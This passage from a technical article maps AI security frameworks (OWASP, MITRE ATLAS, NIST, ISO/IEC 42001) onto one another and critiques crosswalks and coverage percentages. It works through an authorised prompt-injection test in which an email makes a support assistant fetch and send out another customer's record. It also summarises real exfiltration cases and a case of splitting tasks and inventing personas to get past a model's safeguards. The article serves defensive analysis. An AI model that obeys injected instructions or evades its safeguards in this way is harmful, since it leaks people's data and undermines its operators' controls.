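| 2. The model invents an address, and the tool sends a customer's record to it | ✓ | | |
| 3. An attacker's email makes the assistant send records to an outside address | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 4. An attacker hides customer data in a query to an outside parcel tracker that the assistant needs | | ✓ | |
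| 5. A malicious email tool copies every message to its maker | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 6. The model's provider quietly substitutes a weaker model | | | ✓ |
| 7. The provider keeps customers' emails for longer than the contract allows | | | ✓ |

One mapper could correctly link LLM03:2026 (excessive agency) to AML.T0086, and another could correctly link AML.T0086 to A.10.3 (supplier reviews). A program that joined the two tables would then link excessive agency to supplier reviews. The company might conclude that its annual review of the model provider addresses the problem with the email tool, although that problem is a setting its own engineers left unchanged.

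The first and third columns may still overlap, because a thorough supplier review might include a bought tool's default settings. But a mapper can establish this only by comparing LLM03:2026 with A.10.3 directly, since the chain provides no evidence for it.

Some mappings can safely be chained. Equal entries can replace each other, and a subset of a subset is still a subset. For example, if AML.T0051 (prompt injection) lies within LLM01:2026, so does its indirect form, AML.T0051.001. If A overlaps B and B lies within C, then A and C share something. But if A and C both lie within a broad entry B, we can't infer how A and C are related. Poisoned training data and a flood of resource-intensive requests can both come under "security" without being the same problem.

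"Supports" is even less reliable, because a control may help with one part of a goal while the next link in the chain concerns another part. Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way that B supports C.

### Two public crosswalks

The 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM list linked to other frameworks under each entry. In the 2026 edition, OWASP replaced those links with a single appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks, including ATLAS, and states the edition of each. Invicti considers this the most immediately useful structural change for anyone with an existing compliance programme. A single appendix is also easier to maintain than ten separate lists.

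The nine frameworks contain very different things, however, so a row can't mean the same in every column.

| Framework in the appendix | What its entries are | What a row could reasonably assert |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP agentic list and GenAI Data Security | Risks | The two risks are equal, overlap, or one contains the other |
| MITRE ATLAS and ATT&CK | Attack techniques | An attacker could use this technique to cause or exploit the problem |
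| MITRE CWE | Common weaknesses in software and hardware | This weakness is a form or a cause of the problem |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Risk areas and suggested actions | The risks overlap, or the action supports reducing the risk |
| NIST AI RMF | Outcomes for an organisation | Achieving the outcome helps to manage the risk |
| AI Controls Matrix | Control objectives | The control supports reducing the risk |
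| OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System | A method for scoring severity | A team can score the problem in this way |

The third column is an interpretation. OWASP describes the list as "mapping risks to leading industry frameworks", and neither that description nor Invicti's account includes a relationship type for the rows. Anyone copying the appendix into a company database should add a relationship-type column and fill it in row by row.

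None of the nine is an ISO standard, so a company preparing for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit might go from an OWASP risk to the NIST AI RMF, then use a crosswalk hosted by NIST to get to ISO. This could suggest where to look in the ISO standard, but it couldn't show that a control there deals with the OWASP risk. The crosswalk pairs Govern 1.7, which is about retiring AI systems safely, with an item on operating and monitoring them, and the two overlap at best. It also refers to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 instead of the published text. NIST warns in *Crosswalk Documents* that listing a crosswalk does not imply that either document fully covers the other.

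OWASP's other crosswalk, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), is much larger and does include ISO standards. It maps 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to 25 frameworks. It has grown quickly since April 2026, when it had 41 vulnerabilities (ten LLM entries, ten agentic entries and 21 from GenAI Data Security) and a headline count of 20 frameworks.

In the April version of the *GenAI Security Crosswalk* documentation, Guilherme Junior gives one question for every mapping file: "which controls from framework X address vulnerability Y?" A row therefore means that a control helps against a risk, which is a form of "supports". This suits ISO/IEC 42001 reasonably well but not ATLAS, whose techniques are attack methods. OWASP still counts ATLAS among the frameworks whose "controls" the crosswalk maps, which repeats the confusion in the bare table.

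Guilherme Junior's documentation describes notes on each mapped control but no field for the relationship type. The word "address" also doesn't specify how much a control achieves, since it could apply both to a control that removes a problem and to one that only helps someone notice it later.

The crosswalk is practical for large companies because it can be exported in several formats. People can read it as text or load it in the common data formats JSON and CSV. It can also be exported as OSCAL, NIST's format for exchanging information about controls, which compliance software can import, and as STIX, which MITRE also uses for ATLAS. But once the rows are in another program, users may no longer see the question that gives the rows their meaning. A careful importer would store the question with the rows and keep the ATLAS rows separate from the controls.

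### What a coverage percentage counts

Compliance tools often reduce a crosswalk to a single number. TheArtOfService's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025 vs ISO 27001:2022* maps the OWASP list to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, "with 62% coverage". In the company's reverse comparison, *ISO 27001:2022 vs OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, coverage is 9%.

Both figures come from dividing the number of directly mapped entries by the number of entries in the starting document:

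5 ÷ 8 = 62.5%

9 ÷ 95 ≈ 9.5%

A big gap between the two directions is expected, because the ISO standard covers far more than language models, but it means that "62% coverage" is meaningless unless the reader knows which framework is covering which. The first calculation also uses the wrong denominator, because it counts eight OWASP "controls" when the list has ten entries, all of them risks. The figure should be 50%, 60% or 70%, depending on how many of the two missing entries have a match.

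The main problem is that an entry counts as covered as soon as it has one link, and better arithmetic wouldn't solve this. In the seven-event example, supplier reviews help with only one of the three events under AML.T0086, yet a percentage based on links would count the whole technique as covered. Counting the technique as one-third covered would hardly be better, since some events are far more likely or harmful than others. The links also concern documents, not the running system, so a dashboard could show 100% while the email tool can still send messages to anyone.

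The GenAI Security Crosswalk also has a scoring page, where users tick the frameworks they have implemented. Guilherme Junior sensibly separates "Self-Assessed" scores from those backed by evidence. The top grade in the April version, "Tool-Validated", required evidence for at least 20 of the 41 entries, so more than half could have none. The accepted evidence included compliance reports as well as attack test results. If those are the reports that the project generates from its own mapping data, they would not help validate the mapping.

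A team that wants a number could measure something more directly tied to the system, such as how many of the risks that apply to it have a tested control. The team should publish both numbers in the fraction, for example "three of seven" rather than "43%", so that readers are more likely to ask about the other four risks.

### AppSec Core, a more formal alternative

Comparing every framework with every other one quickly becomes unmanageable. With 31 documents there are 465 possible pairs. Farinha (2026), in *AppSec Core*, published in November, instead links 31 sources to one common model of the work that engineers do to secure an application. The model has 259 elements of four types:

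- 75 control objectives, which state what must be true
- 69 practices, the ways a team can achieve an objective
- 58 mechanisms, such as tools and settings
- 57 artefacts, the records that show the result.

One objective, for example, is that a system should record enough about its use for people to detect abuse and review it later. One expected artefact is a log stream, and the support assistant's activity log might qualify. Because each element has a type, software can reject a version in which an objective has no practice, but it can't check whether a link to an outside document is right.

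Farinha explains what a link means more explicitly than most mappers do. A requirement in a testing standard maps to the objective it states. A weakness or attack maps to the objective whose control would prevent it. For a law, only the engineering content maps to an objective. Each link in the curated mappings has a reason and a strength. A link is "strong" if the source states the same thing as the objective, and "bounded" if the source states only part of it or has a different scope. Farinha also records what the model leaves out, which was 789 of the 3,247 relevant rows in twenty technical sources.

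The common model doesn't remove the chaining problem, because two source entries linked to the same objective may each match a different part of it. Farinha does not present the links as a crosswalk between the sources. To check the links, Farinha used 138 pairs of entries that should match, taken from the references to other documents in NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. The two entries in a pair had the same main objective in 42.8% of cases, compared with 8.7% when Farinha shuffled the pairs at random. They shared at least one objective in 70.3% of cases, compared with 21.2% for the shuffled pairs. The links are much better than chance, but a team that relied on them to translate one standard into another would often go wrong. The check was not fully independent, because Farinha had used an earlier run of it to correct some of the mappings.

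Shuffling exposed a more serious weakness in a second set of links, which a program had generated from similarities in wording. Earlier papers on the project had reported that these links agreed with outside references for 100% of entries in one comparison and 97.46% in another. With shuffled pairs, agreement was still 98.2% and 97.3%. Two entries counted as agreeing if they shared any of the model's ten domains, and each entry's links covered about half of those domains, so almost any two entries would have passed. Farinha no longer treats those results as validation, and in a spot check of 30 links from each set judged 63% of the automatic links wrong, compared with 17% of the curated ones.

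This matters for AI security because ATLAS, OWASP's 2025 LLM list, the NIST AI RMF and NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks have only the automatic links. Together with an OWASP list on machine learning, they contain 404 items. About 66% had a link above the threshold, short of the 70% criterion Farinha had set in advance. Several language models reviewed the other 137 items. Farinha then corrected their work and concluded that these items could all fit within the existing elements. ISO/IEC 42001 is not among the 31 sources, and much of it would not fit, because the model used for the mapping excludes organisational matters such as staff training and supplier contracts.

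The model may be useful even with imperfect links. In a separate study, a coding agent that received requirements derived from AppSec Core and its companion manual passed 93.0% of a benchmark's security tests, up from 77.4% without them. That result concerns the requirements, which could be good even if they were mapped badly to outside standards. Farinha wrote the manual, built the model from it and curated the mappings alone. According to Farinha, the most important next step in checking the links is an independent review of a sample, with a measure of agreement.

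## One attack described in all three frameworks

Suppose a tester attacks the support assistant with the company's permission. The tester first adds two invented customers, Anna and Ben, to the customer records. Ben's order history contains an unusual phrase, which will be easy to recognise if it turns up anywhere else. The attack has four steps:

1. The tester writes to the support mailbox from Anna's address. The email asks about a late spare part, but it also contains text written as instructions to the assistant.
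2. The application passes the email to the model, and the model follows the instructions.
3. The model requests Ben's record. The application fetches it through the shared account, which can read every customer's record.
4. The model writes a message containing Ben's order history and asks for it to go to an outside address. The email tool sends it without anyone reviewing it.

A real attacker would ask for as many records as possible, but one is enough to prove the weakness.

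Researchers at Zenity carried out almost the same attack in June 2025, and MITRE records it as case study AML.CS0037. They used Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build a customer service agent modelled on one at the consultancy McKinsey. The agent read a support inbox, looked up each sender's history and emailed a suitable consultant. The researchers got it to send them a whole file from its document store and every record in its customer database. Microsoft fixed the problem, though other prompts may still work. Because the researchers attacked their own agent, the case is good evidence that the attack works but no evidence that criminals use it.

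### The OWASP entries

The LLM list has separate entries for how the attacker got in, the condition that made the attack possible, and the harm it caused. The agentic list also has an entry for what the assistant did with its tools.

| Part of the attack | LLM list | Agentic list |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point: text in Anna's email changes what the model does | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection | ASI01:2026 Agent Goal Hijack |
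| Condition: the shared account can read every record, and the email tool accepts any recipient | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | ASI03:2026 Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| Action: the assistant uses its lookup and email tools against a customer | No separate entry | ASI02:2026 Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| Harm: Ben's order history reaches a stranger | LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure | No separate entry |

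OWASP's advice to read both lists makes sense here, because each fills a gap in the other.

Keeping the parts separate matters because they can combine differently. Infosecurity Magazine describes prompt injection as a route to several kinds of harm. For example, the same email could have made the assistant promise Anna a refund that the rules don't allow, in which case the harm would be LLM07:2026 Misinformation.

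The labels also affect the fix. If the tester filed the attack only under prompt injection, the engineers might build a filter for hostile emails and leave the shared account unchanged. If the tester filed it only under disclosure, the compliance team would know that data had leaked but not what to change.

### The ATLAS sequence

MITRE's July 2026 data file has a technique for every step, and two for the lookup.

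| Step | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The email arrives | Initial Access | AML.T0093 Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application |
| 2. The model follows the instructions | Execution | AML.T0051.001 LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| 3. The application fetches Ben's record | Privilege Escalation | AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| 3. The application fetches Ben's record | Collection | AML.T0085.001 Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools |
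| 4. The email tool sends it out | Exfiltration | AML.T0086 Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

AML.T0053 appears under three tactics in the file. Privilege Escalation fits best here because Anna could not open Ben's record herself. AML.T0085.001 describes the purpose of the same lookup, which is to gather data worth stealing.

The injection in step 2 also fits AML.T0051.002 Triggered, and MITRE's case studies differ on which sub-technique they use. In AML.CS0039, researchers at Cato Networks put hostile text in a support ticket. When a support engineer used an AI model to help with the ticket, the model collected details of other tickets and posted them in a reply that the researchers could read. MITRE codes that injection as Indirect, but it codes the first successful injection in the Zenity case as Triggered, probably because an incoming email was enough to start the agent. The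 company should record both sub-techniques, because an analyst who searches for similar cases under Indirect alone would miss the Zenity case, which is the closest match.

AML.T0080 AI Agent Context Poisoning does not belong in this record. Its two sub-techniques cover changes to an agent's memory and to a conversation thread, and the tester changed neither. The thread sub-technique could apply if Anna wrote again and the application gave the model her earlier email along with the new one. Even without any change to the agent, the assistant might read the instructions again months later if someone copied Anna's email into her list of past complaints. MITRE covers this possibility by listing AML.T0093 under Persistence as well as Initial Access.

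The tester already knew which tools the assistant had, but an outsider would have to find out. The Zenity case has 14 steps, and the researchers collected no customer data until the twelfth. Their first emails asked for a reply at a different address, only to check for an agent. The appliance company could watch for such requests in the activity log, including any that fail. It should also log which email led to each tool call. Otherwise, an analyst could see that the assistant had fetched Ben's record but not why.

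### Where three controls stop the attack

| Control | How it works | Step it stops | Closest ATLAS mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record limit | The application identifies the customer who wrote in and can open only that customer's record | 3 | AML.M0026 Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration |
| Recipient limit | The email tool accepts only the address in that customer's record | 4 | AML.M0033 Input and Output Validation for AI Agent Components |
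| Approval | A person reviews messages that meet a fixed rule before the email tool sends them | 4 | AML.M0029 Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions |

None of these controls stops step 2, so the model may still follow hostile instructions. MITRE links AML.M0033 to prompt injection because validation can include removing hostile text from an input, but the recipient limit does not remove such text. If the company copied that link into its records, the records would wrongly show prompt injection as dealt with.

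The recipient limit is a version of the recipient check from earlier sections, and it has a serious gap. The tester asked for Ben's order history to be sent to an outside address, but could have asked for it in the ordinary reply. That reply would pass the check because it goes to Anna, the customer who wrote in. The Cato researchers got their data in much the same way.

| Control in place | The email asks for Ben's record at an outside address | The email asks for Ben's record in the reply to Anna |
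|---|---|---|
| None | The attack succeeds | The attack succeeds |
| Recipient limit only | The email tool refuses | The attack succeeds |
| Approval only | Depends on the rule and the reviewer | Depends on the rule and the reviewer |
| Record limit only | The model never receives Ben's record | The model never receives Ben's record |

The record limit is therefore the most important control against this attack, and it has to work outside the model. The consultancy Kroll describes a document storage application whose model can read every user's files but is instructed to fetch only the current user's. An attacker who succeeds with prompt injection can bypass that instruction. In the simplest design for the support assistant, the model would have no way to choose which customer's record to retrieve. The application would identify who had written in and supply that customer's record.

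The recipient limit is still worth having because the model might invent an address and send Anna's own order history there, which the record limit would not prevent. The two limits also work together when an attacker forges Ben's address and asks for replies at a new one. The application opens Ben's record, but the email tool uses the address already in it, so Ben gets the puzzling reply instead of the attacker.

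Approval is harder to design because someone has to define what counts as an unusual message. One rule could hold any message that contains another customer's order number, which ordinary code can check without the model. Once the record limit is in place, this rule should almost never apply, so a held message would also warn that something had failed. Another rule could hold messages that promise money. According to Cyber Security News, OWASP recommends human approval for sensitive, irreversible actions, and a sent email is hard to take back. The approval step belongs inside the email tool, where the model can't skip it.

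Reviewers need to see the full message and the real recipient, because a hostile email could also shape the model's summary. MITRE ATLAS lists making a model's output look trustworthy as a technique, AML.T0067 LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation. An approval step that shows only the summary would therefore expose the company to a risk that did not apply before, ASI09:2026 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation.

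The three controls only partly protect the document store. The assistant can read every document in it, including internal repair notes, and could put one in a reply to Anna. The record limit does not apply to documents, and the order-number rule would miss most of them. The Zenity researchers took a file from their agent's document store as well as the customer records, so the company should investigate this gap as a separate finding.

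### The governance requirements

The links below are judgements about which requirement each control helps to meet, because neither the NIST AI RMF nor ISO/IEC 42001 has an entry on restricting an assistant to one customer's record.

| Control | NIST AI RMF 1.0 outcome | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Annex A control |
|---|---|---|
| Record limit | Map 4.2: the organisation identifies and documents internal risk controls for the system's components. Measure 2.10: it examines and documents privacy risk | A.6.2.2 AI system requirements and specification |
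| Recipient limit | Measure 2.7: it evaluates and documents security and resilience | A.6.2.4 AI system verification and validation |
| Approval | Map 3.5: it defines, assesses and documents human oversight | A.9.2 Processes for responsible use of AI systems; A.3.2 AI roles and responsibilities |

Measure 2.7 and A.6.2.4 also cover tests of the other two controls. But a company could meet Measure 2.7 by documenting that its assistant gives Ben's record to anyone who asks. The record of the attack therefore also needs a link to Manage 1.3, under which the company plans and documents its response to high-priority risks.

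The ISO links are less direct than they appear. According to OWASP's *1. General controls*, part of the AI Exchange, ISO/IEC 42001 does not go into matters such as "how and when exactly sensitive data is used in engineering". Its Annex A also has no control devoted to access rights, although ISO/IEC 27001 has one. A.6.2.2 is useful because it requires the company to write down what the system must do. The company could write, "While handling an email, the assistant can open only the sender's record", and an auditor could then check the assistant against that requirement.

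Teams can find ready-made technical wording in OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard. OWASP describes the standard as supplying the technical controls that risk frameworks refer to, and leaves governance to documents such as the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

### Evidence that each control works

Repeating the original attack is necessary but gives only weak evidence that the controls work. Most of the hostile emails in the earlier test never made the model request an outside address, so they didn't test the recipient check. If nothing leaks in a retest, the controls could be working, or the model could have happened not to follow the emails' instructions.

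The engineers should therefore also test the two limits without the model, using a program that makes the requests a fooled model would make.

- For the record limit, the program requests Ben's record while the application is handling an email from Anna. The evidence is a log of the refusal, together with a search that finds Ben's unusual phrase in no model input and no sent message.
- For the recipient limit, the program tries an outside address, then Anna's address with an outside address in copy, then an address one letter different from Anna's. The evidence is three refusals and one ordinary message that does reach Anna. Without the ordinary message, a broken tool that refused everything would pass.
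- For approval, the tester plants messages that break the rule among ordinary ones. The evidence is a log showing that the email tool held each planted message, and a count of how many the reviewers rejected.

The count should be read cautiously because people are less consistent than code. Suppose the reviewers reject all 20 planted messages. If they normally miss a share *p* of such messages, and each decision is independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 14%. So a perfect score on 20 messages can't rule out a miss rate of one in eight. Reviewers may also be more alert during a test than during routine work.

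Planting a recognisable record, as the tester did with Ben's, is an established method. MITRE suggests it in its red-teaming mitigation, AML.M0035, to test for AML.T0057 LLM Data Leakage. That mitigation isn't linked to AML.T0085.001 or AML.T0086, so a company that built its test plan from the links alone could leave out tests of the lookup and the sending.

Each test log should record the date and the versions of the application, system prompt and model. A screenshot of the email tool's settings would be weaker evidence because it doesn't show what happens when a request breaks the rule.

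### The joint record

The company can now put everything in one record, shown below as it would look after the repair. The last column shows whether someone could fill in each field from the others.

| Field | Content | Could the other fields supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A customer's email can make the assistant fetch another customer's record and send it to any address | No. Someone has to test the assistant |
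| Owner | Head of customer support for the finding and approvals; software engineering for the record limit; IT operations for the recipient limit | No. The company has to decide |
| OWASP entry | LLM01:2026, LLM03:2026 and LLM02:2026; ASI01:2026, ASI02:2026 and ASI03:2026 | Partly. A well-written finding suggests them |
| ATLAS technique | AML.T0093; AML.T0051.001 and AML.T0051.002; AML.T0053; AML.T0085.001; AML.T0086 | Partly. The finding must describe each step |
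| Control | Record limit; recipient limit; approval for unusual messages | No. The entries offer options, and the company chooses |
| Governance requirement | NIST Map 3.5, Map 4.2, Measure 2.7, Measure 2.10 and Manage 1.3; ISO A.3.2, A.6.2.2, A.6.2.4 and A.9.2 | Partly. A crosswalk can suggest candidates |
| Evidence | Dated logs of the repeated attack, the direct tests of both limits and the planted messages | No. Someone has to run the tests |
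| Editions | OWASP LLM list 2026; OWASP agentic list 2026; ATLAS 2026.07; NIST AI RMF 1.0; ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Only for OWASP, whose identifiers include the year |

Software could draft the three fields marked "partly", but a person would have to check them against the finding. For example, a program that started from AML.T0086 could propose LLM04:2026 Supply Chain, which would be right for a malicious email tool but wrong for this attack. The ATLAS release needs its own field because a technique's identifier stays the same when its text changes. MITRE last changed AML.T0053 on 31 July 2026, so an analyst who cited it in June may have read a different description from one who cited it in August.

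The finding, owner, control and evidence fields are specific to this company, and the safety of Ben's data depends on them. A record that listed every framework identifier but left those four fields blank would look thorough, but the assistant would still send Ben's order history to strangers.

### Leaving out one framework

Without the OWASP lists, the record would describe only what an attacker did. The company could repair the two tools, repeat the hostile emails and close the finding. LLM03:2026 prompts a broader search for functions, permissions and independence that the assistant doesn't need. That search would probably reveal the assistant's access to internal repair notes, which the tester's attack didn't involve. It would also give the team a reason to test for accidents.

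Without ATLAS, the company might well fix the wrong tool first. OWASP's LLM entries are the same whether Ben's order history goes to an outside address or back to Anna. A team using only those entries could add the recipient limit, see the original attack fail and assume that Ben's data was safe. ATLAS separates collecting the data from sending it out, which draws attention to the lookup, and the Cato case study shows data leaving in an ordinary reply. A careful engineer could work this out from the four plain steps at the start, but would have to think of the variation without help.

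Without a governance standard, the engineers could still build all three controls. But nobody would have to decide what to do about the repair notes or repeat the tests after the next change. Another team that later built an assistant for the sales department might connect it to the same shared account.

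## How well the frameworks match: the evidence

The attack on the support assistant fits all three frameworks, but one convenient example can't show how often real events do. In *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026) compared 52 ATLAS case studies with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. They used directed content analysis, which means choosing categories in advance and then reading each case to see which ones apply. They found "substantial but uneven alignment", with three kinds of gap.

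Some OWASP categories rarely appear in the cases. Misinformation is a likely example, since it needs no attacker. Other weaknesses depend on the kind of data a system handles (its modality). For example, a list written for language models is little help with the fraud against a tax authority's facial recognition system. The OWASP list also leaves out attackers' preparations, such as the emails Zenity's researchers sent to find out whether an agent ran the inbox. This is hardly a fault, because the list is meant for problems developers can fix, and they can't stop a stranger from opening an email account.

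"Substantial but uneven" is a sensible description of the match because a single percentage could hide the gaps. In an invented example, 40 of the 52 cases fit at least one OWASP entry, but all 40 fall under the same four of the ten entries. The match is then 77% counted by cases but 40% counted by entries.

The proportions also depend on which attacks people chose to publish. MITRE numbers its case studies from AML.CS0000, and the OpenClaw investigation brought the series to AML.CS0051, for a total of 52. Ogbanufe and Agrawal therefore probably coded the whole catalogue as it stood in February 2026. If so, four of their cases, or about 8%, came from two weeks of research on one product.

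### Six security goals

*From Models to Services* compares the frameworks with an outside standard of six security goals for models offered as an online service. It rates a framework as covering a goal if the framework lists concrete threats or requirements for it. The rating is "partly" if the framework deals with the goal only through general governance or a neighbouring category. The table shows the results for the four frameworks most relevant to the support assistant.

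| Goal | What it requires | OWASP LLM list, 2025 edition | ATLAS | NIST AI RMF with AI 600-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and application confidentiality | Outsiders do not learn the model's weights, design or identity, or the system prompt | Covered | Covered | Partly | Partly |
| User and data confidentiality | Prompts, retrieved text and training data do not reach unauthorised parties | Covered | Covered | Covered | Partly |
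| Behavioural integrity | The model follows the provider's policy and the proper order of authority between developer and user | Covered | Covered | Covered | Partly |
| Service integrity | The customer gets, and pays for, the model in the contract, and model files run no hidden code | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Availability and cost | The service keeps responding and costs stay bounded during an attack | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Partly |
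| Accountability and provenance | People can trace outputs and models to their source and audit behaviour | No entry cited | No technique cited | Covered | Covered |

The Cloud Security Alliance's threat taxonomy and red-teaming guide also list abuse of resources, but they only partly cover service integrity and accountability. The EU AI Act partly covers the first four goals, because the relevant articles apply only to high-risk systems and to general-purpose models with systemic risk. It covers accountability by requiring machine-readable marks on synthetic content.

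Service integrity is the weakest row. The supply chain entries in OWASP and ATLAS deal with malicious files, which are only part of the goal. The rest concerns the provider's honesty, and *From Models to Services* defines it with two conditions that must hold for every request *x*:

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

In the first condition, M\* is the model in the contract and S is whatever the provider actually runs. D measures how far apart their typical outputs are, and ε is a small allowance for harmless differences in hardware and software. In the second condition, τ is the number of tokens used, which are the fragments of text providers use to measure and price their services. The bill, c, must equal the published price, π, for that many tokens.

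The appliance company couldn't check either condition by reading the assistant's replies. The same model can answer the same email in different ways, so one odd reply doesn't show that the model was replaced. Billing is even harder to check because some models produce hidden reasoning tokens before they answer. The customer pays for these tokens, which often outnumber the visible ones by more than ten to one.

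*From Models to Services* cites an audit of nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in mid-2024, in which 11 of 31 services produced outputs that differed from those of the original models. A difference doesn't prove intent to cheat, since a provider might have compressed a model to save money without thinking that customers would notice. But a customer who had tested the original model would then be using one they hadn't tested.

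The auditors' method is the only defence of service integrity in the review that a customer can use alone. It compares sets of answers from the service with sets from the original model. Its median chance of detecting a distortion was 77.4%, with an average of ten answers per prompt. The appliance company could use the full test only if the original model were public. With a closed model, the company could compare this month's answers with last month's. That might show a change, but not whether the first version was the right one.

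### A listed risk without a studied defence

OWASP, ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance all list attacks on availability and cost, but none of the 50 defences in *From Models to Services* addresses them. Only five of the review's 120 studies cover these attacks, compared with 53 on behavioural integrity. *From Models to Services* treats low counts like this as lower bounds, because the review may have missed some papers.

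One of the attacks could be sent to the support assistant by email. Researchers hid decoy reasoning problems in text that an application would retrieve, and the model worked through them before giving its usual answer. On one set of questions, this made models up to 46 times slower. A single email could therefore cost the appliance company as much as dozens of ordinary ones. Limiting the number of emails per sender would not prevent this, but limiting the tokens per email would at least cap the loss.

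The lack of studied defences is less alarming than it sounds, because spending limits like that token limit are ordinary engineering and few researchers would write a paper about one. The more important gap is in evidence about how well such limits work, including whether they cut off customers with long but honest complaints.

The coverage ratings need similar care, because they describe what the documents cover and don't measure how well a system is protected. The review also counts LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption only towards availability, although it notes that the entry includes copying a model through its interface, which would violate model confidentiality. Another reviewer could reasonably have counted the entry towards both.

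### What incident databases record

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) starts from incidents instead of published frameworks. Its taxonomy has nine domains, which Huwyler used to sort 133 reports that appeared in the AI Incident Database between 30 May and 17 November 2025.

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
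| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| The other six domains together | 9 | 7% |

Unreliable outputs are errors, such as invented facts, that occur without outside manipulation. ATLAS has no techniques for them, so a company that relied on ATLAS alone would leave more than a quarter of these incidents unaddressed. This share is consistent with the high count for misinformation in OWASP's incident data, though both counts rely on public reports.

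The largest category, misuse, is harder to interpret because Huwyler includes both prompt injection, in which someone attacks an AI application, and deepfakes, in which someone uses AI to deceive people. The appliance company could prevent harm from prompt injection by limiting its assistant's permissions, but those limits wouldn't stop a scammer from imitating its chief executive's voice. The 61% figure doesn't show how many incidents were of each kind.

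Huwyler reports that all 133 incidents fitted the taxonomy. But Huwyler alone designed the categories, sorted the incidents and judged the result. An incident would also be unlikely to fall outside a domain that includes any "unintended, unethical, or malicious" use of AI. A better test would be to give other people the definitions and a new set of incidents, and see whether they chose the same domains.

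The paper's methods and results sections also contradict each other. In the methods section, the period is 2019 to 2025 and the most common failures are unreliable outputs and biases. In the results section, the period is less than six months of 2025 and misuse is the most common failure. Huwyler thinks the low counts for bias probably reflect what companies disclose, which is plausible but doesn't explain the contradiction. Misuse and plain errors are probably both common in public reports, but the percentages are not a sound basis for setting budgets.

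### The breach of Mexican government systems

Attackers used AI tools, including Claude and ChatGPT, to automate reconnaissance and develop ways to break into Mexican government systems, according to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*. The breach began in late December 2025 and exposed about 150 GB of tax and voter data.

OWASP included the breach in an incident round-up published in April 2026. Claw Times reports that OWASP filed it under LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency, LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure and ASI02:2026 Tool Misuse and Exploitation. In October, MITRE added the breach to ATT&CK as a campaign, its term for a set of related intrusions over a period.

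The two records reflect different views of what happened. Excessive agency is a weakness in an AI application, but nobody has reported that the attackers exploited such a weakness at the Mexican agencies. They used AI to attack other computer systems, so an agency without a chatbot could have lost the same data.

Evidence from one part of the campaign, an intrusion at a water and drainage utility near Monterrey, supports this reading. The security company Dragos examined 350 files and other traces from the intrusion. Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026) reports that the vast majority were malicious scripts written by AI. A defender would have to detect or block those scripts in the same way as scripts written by a person.

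OWASP had good reason to include the breach. It described an earlier round-up as tracking exploits "involving or targeting Generative AI", which is broad enough to cover attacks that merely use it. That round-up also included a deepfake voice scam against banks (OWASP, 2025). Readers who follow AI security will want to know about such cases, but the Top 10 lists have no entry for them, so any label from those lists will fit poorly.

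The labels fit poorly even when applied to the attackers' own AI agent. That agent did use tools in a harmful way, but ASI02:2026 is meant to help the people who run an agent prevent harm, and the attackers wanted the harm. Excessive agency also fits poorly, because the attackers gave their agent the power their task required, which is not excessive by OWASP's definition.

The model's provider is in a different position because its own product was involved. MITRE records an earlier campaign, from September 2025, in which a probable Chinese espionage group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations. The operators split their attacks into small tasks and invented personas to get around the model's safeguards. If the attackers in Mexico did something similar, Anthropic could fairly record a jailbreak, which means getting a model to break its provider's rules.

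| Whose system the record describes | Role of AI | Suitable label |
|---|---|---|
| A Mexican government agency | The attackers' tool | The ATT&CK techniques used at each step |
| The model's provider | A target, if attackers bypassed its safeguards | AML.T0054 LLM Jailbreak |
| The attackers | Their own agent | None is needed, since nobody wants to protect it |

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic also chose ATT&CK for this purpose, using it to classify real attacks in which the attackers used AI. Their results challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or number of techniques is a good measure of the danger they pose. Anthropic has some interest in describing these events as the behaviour of attackers instead of a weakness in its product, but ATT&CK is a sound choice for describing the victims' side.

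Asking whether the attack would still have worked if the victim had no AI systems can usually separate the two kinds of case. The attack in Mexico would have, so the victims' records need no OWASP entry for LLM applications. The same OWASP round-up includes an incident in which an OpenClaw agent deleted the contents of a user's inbox. It would not have happened without the agent, and excessive agency is a good label for it.

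The test also works for attacks that use AI against AI. An attacker could use a chatbot to write 200 hostile emails to the support assistant. The emails would achieve nothing without the assistant, so LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection applies regardless of how they were written. The use of a chatbot belongs in the notes on the attacker.

A wrong label can lead to a wrong decision. A manager who labeled the Mexican breach excessive agency might spend money restricting the company's AI agents, when the breach was a better reason to repair exposed servers and watch for intruders. Automatic classifiers could make the same mistake many times, since a report of this breach mentions an AI model, tools and stolen data.

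### Agreement between mappers

*From Models to Services* and Huwyler both sort threats from the OWASP list, and the table compares their choices for six entries. The first results column uses the links to OWASP given in *From Models to Services*, while the second matches each entry to the domain where Huwyler names the same threat.

| OWASP entry | Goal in *From Models to Services* | Domain in Huwyler's taxonomy |
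|---|---|---|
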